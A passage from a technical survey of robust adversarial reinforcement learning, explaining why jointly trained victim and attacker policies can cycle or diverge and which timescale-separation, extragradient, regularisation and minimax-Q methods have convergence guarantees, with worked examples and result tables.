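where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two estimates, $S$ is their average size and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. This is very small. Both critics learn from the same target, so if they differ by $d$, their ordinary squared errors add up to at least $d^2/2$. The penalty is therefore at most $\lambda/(2S)$ of the ordinary loss, or one part in a million when the estimates average 50.

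Such a small term seems unlikely to matter much once the estimates have grown. The penalty's reported effect also follows no clear pattern. On Walker-Run, the robustness score was 214 without it, 239 at a $\lambda$ of 0.00001, 264 at 0.0001, 205 at 0.001 and 216 at 0.01, with spreads of about 50. These differences may be due to chance, in which case any improvement more plausibly came from the attacker's new reward.

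The 2025 and 2026 papers share their test set-up and some baseline results, so a reader can compare their results. The table gives average returns over five training runs, in each case against a new attacker trained on the frozen victim.

| Task | RARL | Temperature schedule | Five critics (2025) | Risk and consistency (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 | 254 | 342 | 300 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 | 293 | 313 | 310 |
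| Hopper-Hop | 14 | 9 | 97 | |
| Pole swing-up, rare rewards | 107 | 111 | 335 | |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 | 145 | | 190 |
| Pole balancing | 497.8 | 498.3 | | 498.5 |

The 2026 paper doesn't compare its method with the five-critic one, which did better on both tasks they share. The 2026 method's gain on Hopper-Stand is uncertain because the spread between runs, 191, was as large as the average. The temperature schedule has no consistent advantage over plain RARL in these results, in contrast to Reddi and colleagues' average over 15 tasks. Five runs per task are too few to settle the matter. The 2025 paper also labels the error margins as standard errors, while the 2026 paper labels the same margins as standard deviations.

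Neither paper tested how victims trained without an attacker perform against a new attacker. Wu and colleagues left SAC out of that test in 2025 and reported only its undisturbed score in 2026, on the grounds that it has no attacker of its own. However, one can still train an attacker against a frozen SAC victim. Like Reddi and colleagues, they did not train any victim against a frozen attacker. The results therefore rank versions of joint training against one another, but cannot show how much any of them improves on training against a fixed attacker.

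## Why joint training can cycle or diverge

The guard game has an equilibrium that is easy to compute, but two agents that learn by responding to each other may never reach it. This can happen without sampling noise or neural networks, even if both agents optimise perfectly.

### Exact best responses

Suppose that the guard starts by watching left, and that the agents take turns switching to their exact best responses.

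| Turn | Change | Victim's return after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Victim goes right | 10 |
| 2 | Guard watches right | 0 |
| 3 | Victim goes left | 10 |
| 4 | Guard watches left | 0 |

The fifth turn is the same as the first, so the cycle repeats forever. The victim's worst-case return is 0 after every turn, compared with 0.91 at equilibrium. The cycle begins even if the agents start near the equilibrium. If the victim goes right 51% of the time, the guard's best response is to watch right every time. The agents also cycle if they switch at the same time.

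In *PATROL*, Guo and colleagues use the same argument against repeatedly retraining the victim and the attacker in turn. Their counterexample is matching pennies, where the victim wins if the coins match. If the victim shows heads less than half the time, the best attacker always shows heads. The retrained victim then always shows heads, the next attacker always shows tails, the next victim always shows tails, and the attacker returns to heads. The example assumes that every round of training ends at an exact best response. A developer could instead stop each round early, so that the policies change only a little at a time.

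### Small gradient steps

The standard test case for small steps is the function $f(x,y)=xy$, where one agent picks $x$ to make $f$ small and the other picks $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. The guard game also depends on a product of the two agents' choices. If the victim goes right with probability $\tfrac12+a$ and the guard watches left with probability $\tfrac12+b$, the victim gets through a step with probability $\tfrac12+2ab$, and its return rises with that probability.

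In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, each agent moves along its own slope with step size $\eta$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t$$

Squaring both equations and adding them makes the terms in $x_ty_t$ cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$ this factor is about 1.005, so after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$. The agents spiral outwards, completing a turn about every 63 steps. A smaller step size slows the spiral but can't reverse it. In the guard game, probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the agents end up circling along the edge of that range.

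If the agents take turns, the second one responds to the new $x$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_{t+1}$$

The quantity $x^2-\eta xy+y^2$ then stays constant, so the point $(x,y)$ moves around an ellipse. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at $x=1$, $y=0$, its distance from the equilibrium always stays between 0.976 and 1.026. Taking turns prevents divergence here, but the agents still don't converge to the equilibrium.

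### Last iterates and averages

Points that circle the equilibrium may have an average close to it, so there are two meanings of convergence. A method has last-iterate convergence if the current policies $(x_t,y_t)$ approach an equilibrium as training continues. It has average-iterate convergence if the averages of all policies so far do:

$$\bar x_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}x_t,\qquad \bar y_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}y_t$$

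For $xy$, the first update rule can be rearranged to $y_t=(x_t-x_{t+1})/\eta$. Adding up these differences cancels everything except the first and last points:

$$\bar y_T=\frac{x_0-x_T}{\eta T}$$

A similar formula holds for $\bar x_T$. When the agents take turns, $x_T$ stays bounded, so the average approaches 0. When they move simultaneously with a fixed step size, the points' distance from the equilibrium eventually grows faster than $T$, so the average diverges. The table gives distances from the equilibrium for $\eta=0.1$ and a starting distance of 1.

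| Steps | Simultaneous, last point | Simultaneous, average | By turns, last point | By turns, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 1.44 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

Developers usually deploy the last policy, so a guarantee about the average policy doesn't apply to it. Deploying the average is awkward, because averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their action probabilities. The developer could instead store many old policies and draw from them at random, but the guarantee then depends on how often a policy is drawn. In the guard game, the best-response cycle produces "always right" and "always left" victims equally often. Drawing one of them at every step guarantees 0.91, but drawing one for the whole episode guarantees only 0.5.

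### What Markov games add

Theorems about averages need $f$ to be convex-concave, meaning that it never curves downwards in the minimiser's choice or upwards in the maximiser's. The function $xy$ meets this condition because it is linear in each agent's own choice. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) warn in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that averaging may fail altogether without this property, and that Markov games lack it. Suppose a victim earns a reward of 1 only if it goes right in two successive states, which it does with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Its expected reward $p_1p_2$ curves upwards if both probabilities rise together, and downwards if one rises while the other falls. The return is therefore neither convex nor concave in the victim's policy, and the same can happen with the attacker's.

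Each agent's learning also makes the other's problem non-stationary. Suppose a victim in the guard game has learned by Q-learning that going right is worth 10, and the guard then switches to watching right. With a learning rate of 0.1, each capture lowers the victim's estimate by a tenth, so the estimate is still about 1 after 22 captures in a row. By the time the victim has changed routes, the guard may have switched sides again.

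Players can cycle even if both know the exact value of every action against the current opponent. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich cite a 1990 result by Anne Condon that shows this for games in which only one player moves in each state. This can happen when both players improve their policies independently or when both play best responses. These games always have deterministic optimal policies, so the need to randomise can't be the only cause of cycling.

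Wins can also be non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C. In the guard game, a victim that goes right beats a guard that watches left. A guard that watches right then beats that victim, and a victim that goes left beats that guard. But this last victim loses to the first guard. As Guo and colleagues point out, a victim that beats the latest attacker may be no stronger than its predecessor. A developer who tracks only the win rate against the current opponent can mistake a cycle for steady progress.

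Liu and colleagues tested this in rock-paper-scissors, a non-transitive game. They tried gradient steps and best responses, each with simultaneous and alternating updates, and all four combinations left the victim exploitable. The victim became almost unexploitable only when it took gradient steps while the attacker played a full best response each time, which is an extreme form of timescale separation.

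Finally, one agent can become so strong that the other has nothing to learn from. If the victim always goes right and the guard always watches right, every episode returns 0. The victim would get a return of 10 by going left, but it can't discover this unless it sometimes tries that route. In harder tasks, there may be no policy that succeeds against the attacker. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So et al., 2026) gives the example of a car that has to stay safe in all weather. An attacker that picks an extreme snowstorm and a high starting speed makes every policy lose control, and a car that trains only in such storms never learns to drive in good weather. The paper's method therefore estimates which conditions at least one policy can survive, and restricts the worst-case search to those.

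### When the system itself becomes unstable

In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied RARL on linear systems, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. The state $x$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t$$

where $u$ is the victim's control and $w$ is the attacker's disturbance. The victim tries to minimise a total cost that the attacker tries to maximise:

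$$\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top R_uu_t-w_t^\top R_ww_t\big)$$

The objective penalizes the victim for deviations of the state from zero and for its own effort. The minus sign penalizes the attacker for its force instead of imposing a hard limit on it. Both policies are linear, with $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, so training only has to find $K$ and $L$. The objective is not convex-concave, but under standard conditions every pair $(K, L)$ at which both gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium. Bad local optima therefore can't explain a training failure.

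In the one-dimensional example, each step multiplies the state by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. The system is stable if this factor is between −1 and 1. At equilibrium, $K$ is about −5.50 and $L$ is about 0.88, so the factor is about 0.36 and the system is stable.

Zhang, Hu and Başar first start from $K=-4.6$, which looks like a reasonable controller. Without an attacker, the state shrinks by 37% each step. From a starting state of 1, the total cost is 37, close to the equilibrium victim's 33. The table shows the effect of the attacker raising $L$ against this frozen victim.

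| $L$ | Factor per step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 37 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 103 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |

When $L$ reaches about 2.47, the state stops shrinking and the cost becomes infinite. The attacker has no best response to converge to, and Zhang, Hu and Başar found that it moved straight into the unstable region even with a step size of $10^{-10}$. After that the cost is undefined and training can't continue. The initial victim was stabilising, meaning that it controlled the undisturbed system, but it was not robustly stabilising, which requires that even the strongest attacker can neither raise the cost without limit nor destabilise the system.

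A robustly stabilising start can also fail if the turns are too long. From $K=-6.6$ with 100 updates per turn, the attacker converged safely to $L=-2.56$, but when the victim then trained against this frozen attacker, it too moved into the unstable region. This happened because the victim minimises a total cost from which the penalty on the attacker's force is subtracted. The frozen attacker pushes in proportion to the state, so the victim can lower the total cost by letting the state decay more slowly, which increases the attacker's penalty. Moving $K$ from −6.6 to −4 lowers the cost from 54 to 4.6, and moving it to −3 lowers the cost to −54. The cost falls without limit as $K$ approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable.

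The method that Zhang, Hu and Başar prove correct has two nested loops. The attacker trains until it reaches its best response, the victim takes one small step, and the process repeats. If the first victim is robustly stabilising and the step size is below a stated limit, every later victim is robustly stabilising too. The victim converges to its equilibrium policy, and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of victim updates.

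A developer still has to find a robustly stabilising victim to start from, meaning a stabilising victim whose H-infinity norm is below 1. This norm measures how much the victim can amplify a disturbance. In the example, it is about 1.33 at $K=-4.6$, 0.95 at $K=-6.6$ and 0.75 at equilibrium. Zhang, Hu and Başar lowered the initial victim's norm in small steps until it was below 1. RARL with one update per turn then converged from that starting point.

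In simulations that began from robustly stabilising policies, simultaneous updates with equal step sizes also worked, but some schedules with several attacker updates per turn failed. Zhang, Hu and Başar have no proof for these variants. Simultaneous updates probably succeed here but fail on $xy$ because this cost, unlike $xy$, is curved in each agent's own policy. A simple form of regularisation, adding $0.05x^2-0.05y^2$ to $xy$, reduces the distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps from 1.64 to 0.61.

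The robots in Pinto and colleagues' experiments can't fail in quite this way, because their attackers had a maximum force.

### How hard is the general problem?

Cycling shows that particular methods can fail, but Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, ask whether any efficient method can work for a general smooth function $f(x,y)$. They look for an approximate local solution, a pair $(x,y)$ from which neither player can gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by moving a short distance. A global solution may not exist. For example, if $f=(x-y)^2$, with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, the minimiser always wants to match the maximiser, who always wants to move away. Approximate local solutions always exist if the permitted distance is short enough.

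They prove that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known polynomial-time algorithm. In the standard example, a huge graph consists of separate paths and cycles, and the task is to find another end of a path when given one end. Their theorem covers functions with bounded slopes and curvature, and linear constraints under which one player's choice can restrict the other's.

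An algorithm that can only query the value and gradient of $f$ at chosen points needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of $1/\varepsilon$, the number of variables, and the bounds on slope and curvature to find an approximate local min-max point. Finding an approximate local minimum of a single function is much easier. Each gradient step lowers the function by at least a fixed amount until the search succeeds, so a bounded function allows only a limited number of steps. In a min-max problem, no such quantity has to keep falling, so the players can return to where they started.

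At first, the coupled constraints seemed to limit the theorem's relevance to attackers and victims, who choose their policies separately. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows how much difficulty constraints alone can create. When the two players face different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even if $f$ is bilinear, as $xy$ is. But three results from 2026 show that the general problem is hard without coupling too:

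- Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove PPAD-hardness when every variable can range freely between 0 and 1.
- *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) extends the exponential query bound to this case.
- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove a weaker form of hardness even when each player controls a single number.

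Separate policies therefore no longer explain why zero-sum Markov games might be easier. The better explanation is that hardness results concern the worst function in a very broad class, while the return of a finite Markov game has special structure. If the game is known and the discount factor is fixed, Shapley's operator finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, since each matrix game is a linear program and the operator is a contraction. (Pinto and colleagues' objection about large numbers of actions still applies.)

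Liu and colleagues show that the game has a property called gradient domination, which means that the amount an agent could gain by switching to a best response is at most a constant times the gain its gradient predicts for the best permitted change. So if no small change to a policy helps, no large change helps either. The constant depends on how well the starting states cover the game. In the two-state example, a victim with $p_1=p_2=0$ gains nothing by slightly raising either probability alone, so its gradient is zero. If some episodes start in the second state, the victim learns to go right in that state, and then gains by going right in the first state too.

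Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich use gradient domination to prove that policy gradients with timescale separation reach an approximately optimal worst-case return in a polynomial number of episodes. Their proof, like Shapley's, assumes that an agent can set its action probabilities separately in each state, so it doesn't cover the neural networks in the RARL experiments.

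## Algorithms with convergence guarantees

If the starting states are suitable and the opponent's policy is fixed, gradient domination keeps an agent from getting stuck at a poor policy. Two agents that train together can still cycle, so a convergence proof must also show that the victim stays near its most robust policy while the attacker keeps changing. Daskalakis and colleagues, in their work on policy gradients, and Liu and colleagues both show this using timescale separation, in which the attacker learns much faster than the victim.

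### Why small improvements are enough

Freeze the attacker, and let the advantage $A(s,a)$ be the extra return the victim gets if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ once and then goes back to its current policy $\pi$. Let $d^{\pi}(s)$ be the discounted share of its time that the victim spends in state $s$. If the victim switches to a best response $\pi^*$, it gains

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

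The gradient at $\pi$ gives a different figure for the best change the victim can make:

$$G=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\max_a A(s,a)$$

The gradient weights each state by how often the victim visits it now, while the true gain depends on how often the best response would visit it. The gradient can therefore miss a large gain in a state that the victim rarely reaches. Random starts limit the problem. If episodes start in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$, the victim spends at least a share $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ of its discounted time there under any policy. Combining these facts gives gradient domination:

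$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi}\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}\;G$$

In the earlier two-state example, the victim earns 1 only if it goes right in two successive states. Suppose that 10% of episodes start in the second state and that the victim never goes right. Its gradient implies that always going right would gain 0.1, all from episodes that start in the second state. The true gain is 1, ten times as much. The ratio in the inequality is also ten, ignoring discounting, because the best policy passes through the second state in every episode but only a tenth of episodes start there. If no episode starts there, the ratio is infinite.

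### The mismatch coefficient

In joint training the opponent keeps changing, so the proofs need a bound on this ratio that holds for every opponent. Daskalakis and colleagues call it the minimax mismatch coefficient:

$$C=\max\left\{\max_{\pi_\nu}\ \min_{\pi_\alpha\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi_\nu)}\ \max_s\frac{d^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha}(s)}{\mu(s)},\ \ \max_{\pi_\alpha}\ \min_{\pi_\nu\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi_\alpha)}\ \max_s\frac{d^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha}(s)}{\mu(s)}\right\}$$

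Here $\mathrm{BR}$ is the set of best responses. The left half covers an attacker that best-responds to any victim, and the right half a victim that best-responds to any attacker. If episodes start equally often in each of $n$ states, $C$ is at most $n$. If the agents' best responses lead them to a state where no episode starts, $C$ can be infinite, in which case the theorems give no convergence guarantee.

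The condition is weaker than it may look, because only best responses count. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of a five-state game in which the agents reach one state only if each makes a choice that is never in its interest. The condition can hold even if no episode starts in that state. An older condition, concentrability, covers every pair of policies and would fail in this game.

The coefficient can still be a serious obstacle in real tasks. For example, a robot match usually begins with both robots standing, but a good attacker will often put the victim on its back. A developer with a simulator can start some episodes from that position, but one who trains on physical robots may not be able to.

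Liu and colleagues extend the coefficient to attackers with partial control of a neighbouring agent. They treat the neighbour's normal behaviour as part of the environment, which produces a new Markov game with averaged rewards and transition probabilities. The attacker has full control in the new game, so gradient domination applies as before.

### A full best response before every victim step

The simplest form of timescale separation lets the attacker finish training before the victim moves at all. Liu and colleagues' version repeats two steps:

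1. Train the attacker to a best response against the current victim.
2. Move the victim one small gradient step against this frozen attacker.

The developer wants to maximise the victim's worst-case return, $\phi(\pi_\nu)=\min_{\pi_\alpha}V^{\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha}$. There is usually no formula for $\phi$, but its gradient can be computed without one. When the attacker is at its only best response, a small change to its policy has almost no effect on the return, so the gradient of $\phi$ is the ordinary policy gradient with the attacker held fixed (Danskin's theorem). Each victim step then moves in a direction that increases the worst-case return, whereas in ordinary alternating training it may only exploit the latest attacker's habits.

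In the guard game, suppose the victim starts by going right 90% of the time, which guarantees it a return of only 0.11. The guard's best response is to watch right, so the victim lowers its probability of going right by the step size times the slope. With a step size of 0.01, the probability is within one percentage point of 50% after 22 updates. The victim then overshoots, the guard switches to watching left, and the victim moves back. From then on, the probability stays within 3.3 percentage points of 50%, and the victim's worst-case return stays above 0.8. A step size of 0.001 takes about ten times as many updates but keeps the worst-case return above 0.89, close to the best possible 0.91.

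The guard never settles on one route, switching every time the victim crosses 50%, just as it did when both agents played exact best responses. But because the victim takes small steps, its own strategy varies only slightly over the cycle. This is enough for a developer who needs a robust victim but not a robust attacker.

This idea has a precedent in Condon's 1990 paper, which showed how independent learners can cycle. As Daskalakis and colleagues note, Condon also proved that training converges if one player repeatedly improves its policy while the other computes a best response each time. Zhang, Hu and Başar's nested loops for linear systems follow the same pattern.

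### Two learning rates

A full best response can take millions of steps of play, which is a high price for one victim update. The alternative is to update both agents after every batch, with a much larger learning rate for the attacker:

$$\pi_\alpha\leftarrow \pi_\alpha-\eta_\alpha\nabla_{\pi_\alpha}V,\qquad \pi_\nu\leftarrow \pi_\nu+\eta_\nu\nabla_{\pi_\nu}V,\qquad \eta_\nu\ll\eta_\alpha$$

After each update, the program moves any invalid probabilities back to the nearest valid ones. The proof that this works has four steps:

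1. The attacker's gradient steps bring it closer to a best response, and gradient domination ensures that it can't stall far from one. Each victim step can undo only a little of this progress, so the attacker stays close to a best response on average.
2. The victim's gradient is therefore nearly the slope of $\phi$, and each victim step raises the worst-case return apart from a small error.
3. The return has a maximum, so it can't keep rising. The slope must be small on average over a long run.
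4. By gradient domination for the victim, a small slope means that its worst-case return is close to the best possible.

One complication is that $\phi$ can have corners. In the guard game, the worst-case return rises until the victim reaches 50% and then falls, so it has no slope at the peak. Daskalakis and colleagues apply the argument to a smoothed copy of the function, called the Moreau envelope:

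$$\phi_\lambda(\pi_\nu)=\max_{\pi'}\Big[\phi(\pi')-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\pi_\nu-\pi'\rVert^2\Big]$$

The envelope takes the best nearby value of $\phi$ and subtracts a penalty for distance, which rounds off the corner.

In the guard game with very small steps, the agents settle into a loop in which the guard swings all the way between "always left" and "always right". The victim's swing is smaller by a factor of the square root of the ratio of the attacker's learning rate to the victim's. How much faster the attacker has to learn therefore depends on how small the victim's swing needs to be.

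| Attacker's learning rate divided by victim's | Victim's swing around 50% | Lowest worst-case return in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.89 |

The victim needs a ratio of about 250 to stay within 0.1 of the best worst-case return. Neither Pinto and colleagues' original method nor Zhang and colleagues' alternating training, which switched agents after every update, includes such a separation.

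### What the theorems state

Let $\pi_\nu^{t}$ be the victim after $t$ updates. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a suitable choice of learning rates, both versions satisfy

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu^{t})\ \le\ \min_{\pi_\nu}\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu)+\delta$$

after a number of updates $T$ that is polynomial in $1/\delta$, the mismatch coefficient, the numbers of states and actions, and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem assumes a finite game, exact gradients, and separate action probabilities in each state.

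This is an average of the victims' exploitabilities, which is more useful than the exploitability of an average policy because the developer can pick one stored victim at random and deploy it unchanged. No victim's exploitability can be below the minimum, so at least half of the stored victims are within $2\delta$ of it. The theorem does not cover the last victim in particular, or the attacker, although the developer could obtain a robust attacker from a second run with the learning rates swapped.

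Daskalakis and colleagues proved a similar theorem for two learning rates in 2020. Their theorem covers an attacker with full control and does not assume exact gradients. Their game ends at every step with a probability of at least $\zeta$, which takes the place of a discount factor. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and its rewards, but not its opponent's actions. It estimates its gradient from a single episode with REINFORCE, a standard method that raises the probability of every action taken in proportion to the episode's total reward. The method gives rare actions a large weight to compensate for their rarity, so its estimates become very noisy when some action probabilities are close to zero. Both agents must therefore pick a random action on a small share of steps.

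The price of these relaxations is the number of updates:

| Version | Growth in updates as the error $\delta$ shrinks | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Full best response, exact gradients | $1/\delta^{2}$ (Liu and colleagues' figure) | 4 times |
| Two learning rates, exact gradients | $1/\delta^{10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Two learning rates, sampled gradients | $1/\delta^{12.5}$ | about 5,800 times |

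The first row counts only victim updates. Each of them also requires a complete best response, which the theorem treats as a single step.

The $1/\delta^2$ bound is doubtful. Liu and colleagues show that the square of the envelope's slope shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, then use a lemma to bound the victim's remaining error by a multiple of this square. They credit the lemma to Daskalakis and colleagues, whose theorem bounds the error by a multiple of the slope, not its square. The squared version fails in the guard game. Near 50%, the victim's error is proportional to its distance from 50%, but the squared slope is proportional to the square of that distance, so it shrinks too fast for any fixed multiple of it to bound the error. Without the square, the same argument gives $1/\delta^4$, so halving the error would take 16 times as many updates. Convergence isn't in question, and the method does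 achieve $1/\delta^2$ in the guard game, so the weakness may lie in the proof rather than in the method.

These formulas are too conservative for planning a training run. The full bound of Daskalakis and colleagues on the number of episodes also contains $C^{17.5}$ and $1/\zeta^{48.5}$. If the game ends with probability 0.1 at each step, the second factor alone is about $3\times10^{48}$. They write that they did not try to optimise the bound and that it can almost certainly be improved. The prescribed learning rates are similarly conservative. With exact gradients, the ratio between them grows like $1/\delta^4$. For an error of 0.1, this gives a ratio of 10,000 before any constants, while the guard game needs about 250. The theorems show that a large enough separation between the learning rates works in every finite game with good coverage, but a developer has to find the ratio by experiment.

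### Kuhn poker and RoboSumo

Liu and colleagues tested both versions with neural networks on Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game small enough for a program to compute the attacker's exact best response by searching the game tree. They compared the best-response version, the version with two learning rates at various ratios, and ordinary training with equal rates, and repeated the comparison with two policy gradient methods.

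Victims trained against exact best responses became robust fastest, reached the lowest exploitability and varied least between runs. Training the agents at two different learning rates came close to these results when the ratio between the rates was large enough, and both methods did better than training at equal rates. Since Liu and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly, the results don't depend on how strong a test attacker they could train. The results also go beyond what the theorem covers, because it assumes that both agents see the full state, and poker players can't see each other's cards.

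RoboSumo is a wrestling game between simulated multi-legged robots. Its states and actions are continuous, so nobody can compute an exact best response. Liu and colleagues trained victims for 30 million steps using four methods: different learning rates for the attacker and victim, equal learning rates, self-play, and fictitious play, in which each agent trains against a mixture of its opponent's past policies. They then froze each victim and trained a new attacker against it for 20 million steps.

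At all three attack budgets tested, the new attackers scored lowest against the victims trained with two learning rates. Training was also steadier than with equal rates, which made the victim's score against its current opponent oscillate much more and kept its gradients larger, although the plot of the scores shows a single run. Liu and colleagues present most of these comparisons only as graphs, but they give numbers for victims trained and attacked with different budgets. The attacker's score is its share of wins plus half its share of ties.

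| Victim's training | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Budget 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Budget 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Budget 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In each column, the victim trained for that budget does best, as the theory predicts. Training for too small a budget hurts the victim more than training for too large a one. A victim trained for a budget of 0.3 gives up 0.71 to an attacker with full control, while one trained for full control gives up only 0.06 more than necessary against the weakest attacker. A developer who is unsure of the attacker's powers is therefore safer overestimating them, at least in this game.

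The 0.50 in the bottom right corner is about the best a victim can do if the two robots are identical, since neither side of a symmetrical match can guarantee itself more than half. But the figure comes from attackers trained with PPO, so a stronger attacker might still score higher.

Every method got the same number of training steps, so the comparison is fair. The experiment supports timescale separation over other ways of training two agents together, but it doesn't measure the advantage over training against a frozen attacker, because none of the victims trained that way.

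### Looking ahead to reach the last policy

A developer would usually prefer a guarantee for the final victim, and there are methods that aim for one without needing different learning rates. The extragradient method makes each agent take a trial step, measure the gradient at the point where both trial steps lead, and then apply that gradient from the original point. On the function $xy$, where simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards, one full update is

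$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,(y_t+\eta x_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,(x_t-\eta y_t)$$

The extra terms $-\eta^2x_t$ and $-\eta^2y_t$ pull both agents towards the equilibrium. With these terms, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, so the distance shrinks for any step size below 1. The table gives this distance for a step size of 0.1 and a starting distance of 1.

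| Steps | Simultaneous | By turns | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.64 | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 0.98 | 0.007 |

Optimistic gradient methods get a similar effect with less computation. They use the previous gradient to predict the next one, so they need only one new gradient per step.

The standard proof for these methods requires that a plain gradient update never points away from the equilibrium. In the guard game, the update is always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, which just satisfies the requirement. Daskalakis and colleagues show that other Markov games violate it, even some with a single state. They study von Neumann's ratio game, in which the expected return is

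$$V(x,y)=\frac{x^\top R\,y}{x^\top S\,y}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the players' action probabilities, $R$ holds the rewards and $S$ the probabilities that the game ends. (The guard game has this form, with an ending probability of 1 if the guard catches the victim and 0.1 otherwise.) Their counterexample has only two actions per player and a single equilibrium, yet from some policies the gradient update leads away from it.

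Extragradient nevertheless converged when they simulated this game from a starting point inside the problematic region. It also converged, though more slowly and with oscillations, in a randomly generated game that violated the requirement even right next to the equilibrium. Experiments on random games with several states also suggested that it converges. In 2020 they left open whether the last policy always converges in the ratio game. They also cite a 2020 proof by Lee and colleagues that optimistic gradients converge fast when the game has a fixed length and the players know its transition probabilities. The guaranteed speed depends on a constant that can be arbitrarily small even in one-step games.

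### Regularisation

Another way to stop the cycling is to change the game slightly. Entropy regularisation pays each agent a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by a temperature $\tau$:

$$V_\tau = V+\tau\big(H(\pi_\nu)-H(\pi_\alpha)\big)$$

where $H$ is the discounted total entropy, or randomness, of a policy's action choices. The attacker minimises $V_\tau$, so the minus sign rewards it for randomness too. The bonus acts like friction, since an agent loses some of it by moving towards an extreme policy. (Penalising an agent for moving away from a chosen reference policy, as measured by the KL divergence, works in the same way. Entropy regularisation is the case where the reference policy picks every action equally often.)

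The agents now converge to the equilibrium of the altered game, which is the quantal response equilibrium that Reddi and colleagues used for their temperature schedule. This equilibrium can be less robust than that of the original game. In a one-step version of the guard game, suppose the victim's reward for getting through is 3 on the right and 1 on the left. At the original equilibrium, the guard mostly watches right, and the victim goes right 25% of the time.

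| Temperature | Victim's probability of going right | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 25.3% | 0.747 |
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 |

A high temperature makes training stable but reduces the victim's guaranteed return by a third, while a very low one barely reduces the return but does little to stabilise training. The usual compromise is to lower the temperature during training. Liu and colleagues write that a regularisation method developed for Markov games by Zeng, Doan and Romberg in 2022 would extend their theorem to the last policy, but they don't prove this.

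### Solving a small game in every state

Littman's minimax-Q, from his 1994 paper, avoids cycling by not responding to the attacker's policy at all. It modifies Q-learning so that the victim keeps an estimate for every pair of actions, and values the next state as a matrix game:

$$Q(s,a_\nu,a_\alpha)\leftarrow Q(s,a_\nu,a_\alpha)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\,\mathrm{val}\big[Q(s',\cdot,\cdot)\big]-Q(s,a_\nu,a_\alpha)\Big]$$

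This applies Shapley's operator to one observed step at a time. In the guard game, the two estimates for getting caught settle at 0, and the two for getting through settle at $1+0.9\times0.909=1.818$. The victim then plays the equilibrium policy for the matrix of these four estimates, choosing each route half the time.

The attacker in training can be weak or even random, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Training against a guard that watched left on 99% of steps would eventually produce the same victim, while an ordinary Q-learner would learn to go right every time. The guarantee also applies to the final estimates rather than to an average.

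However, the method requires the victim to observe the attacker's actions, and it has to solve a linear program at every update. The table of estimates also grows quickly because each state needs an entry for every pair of actions. Two agents with ten actions each need 100 entries per state, and a robot with continuous motor forces has infinitely many action pairs. Policy gradient methods avoid these problems.

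### Guarantees for more general games

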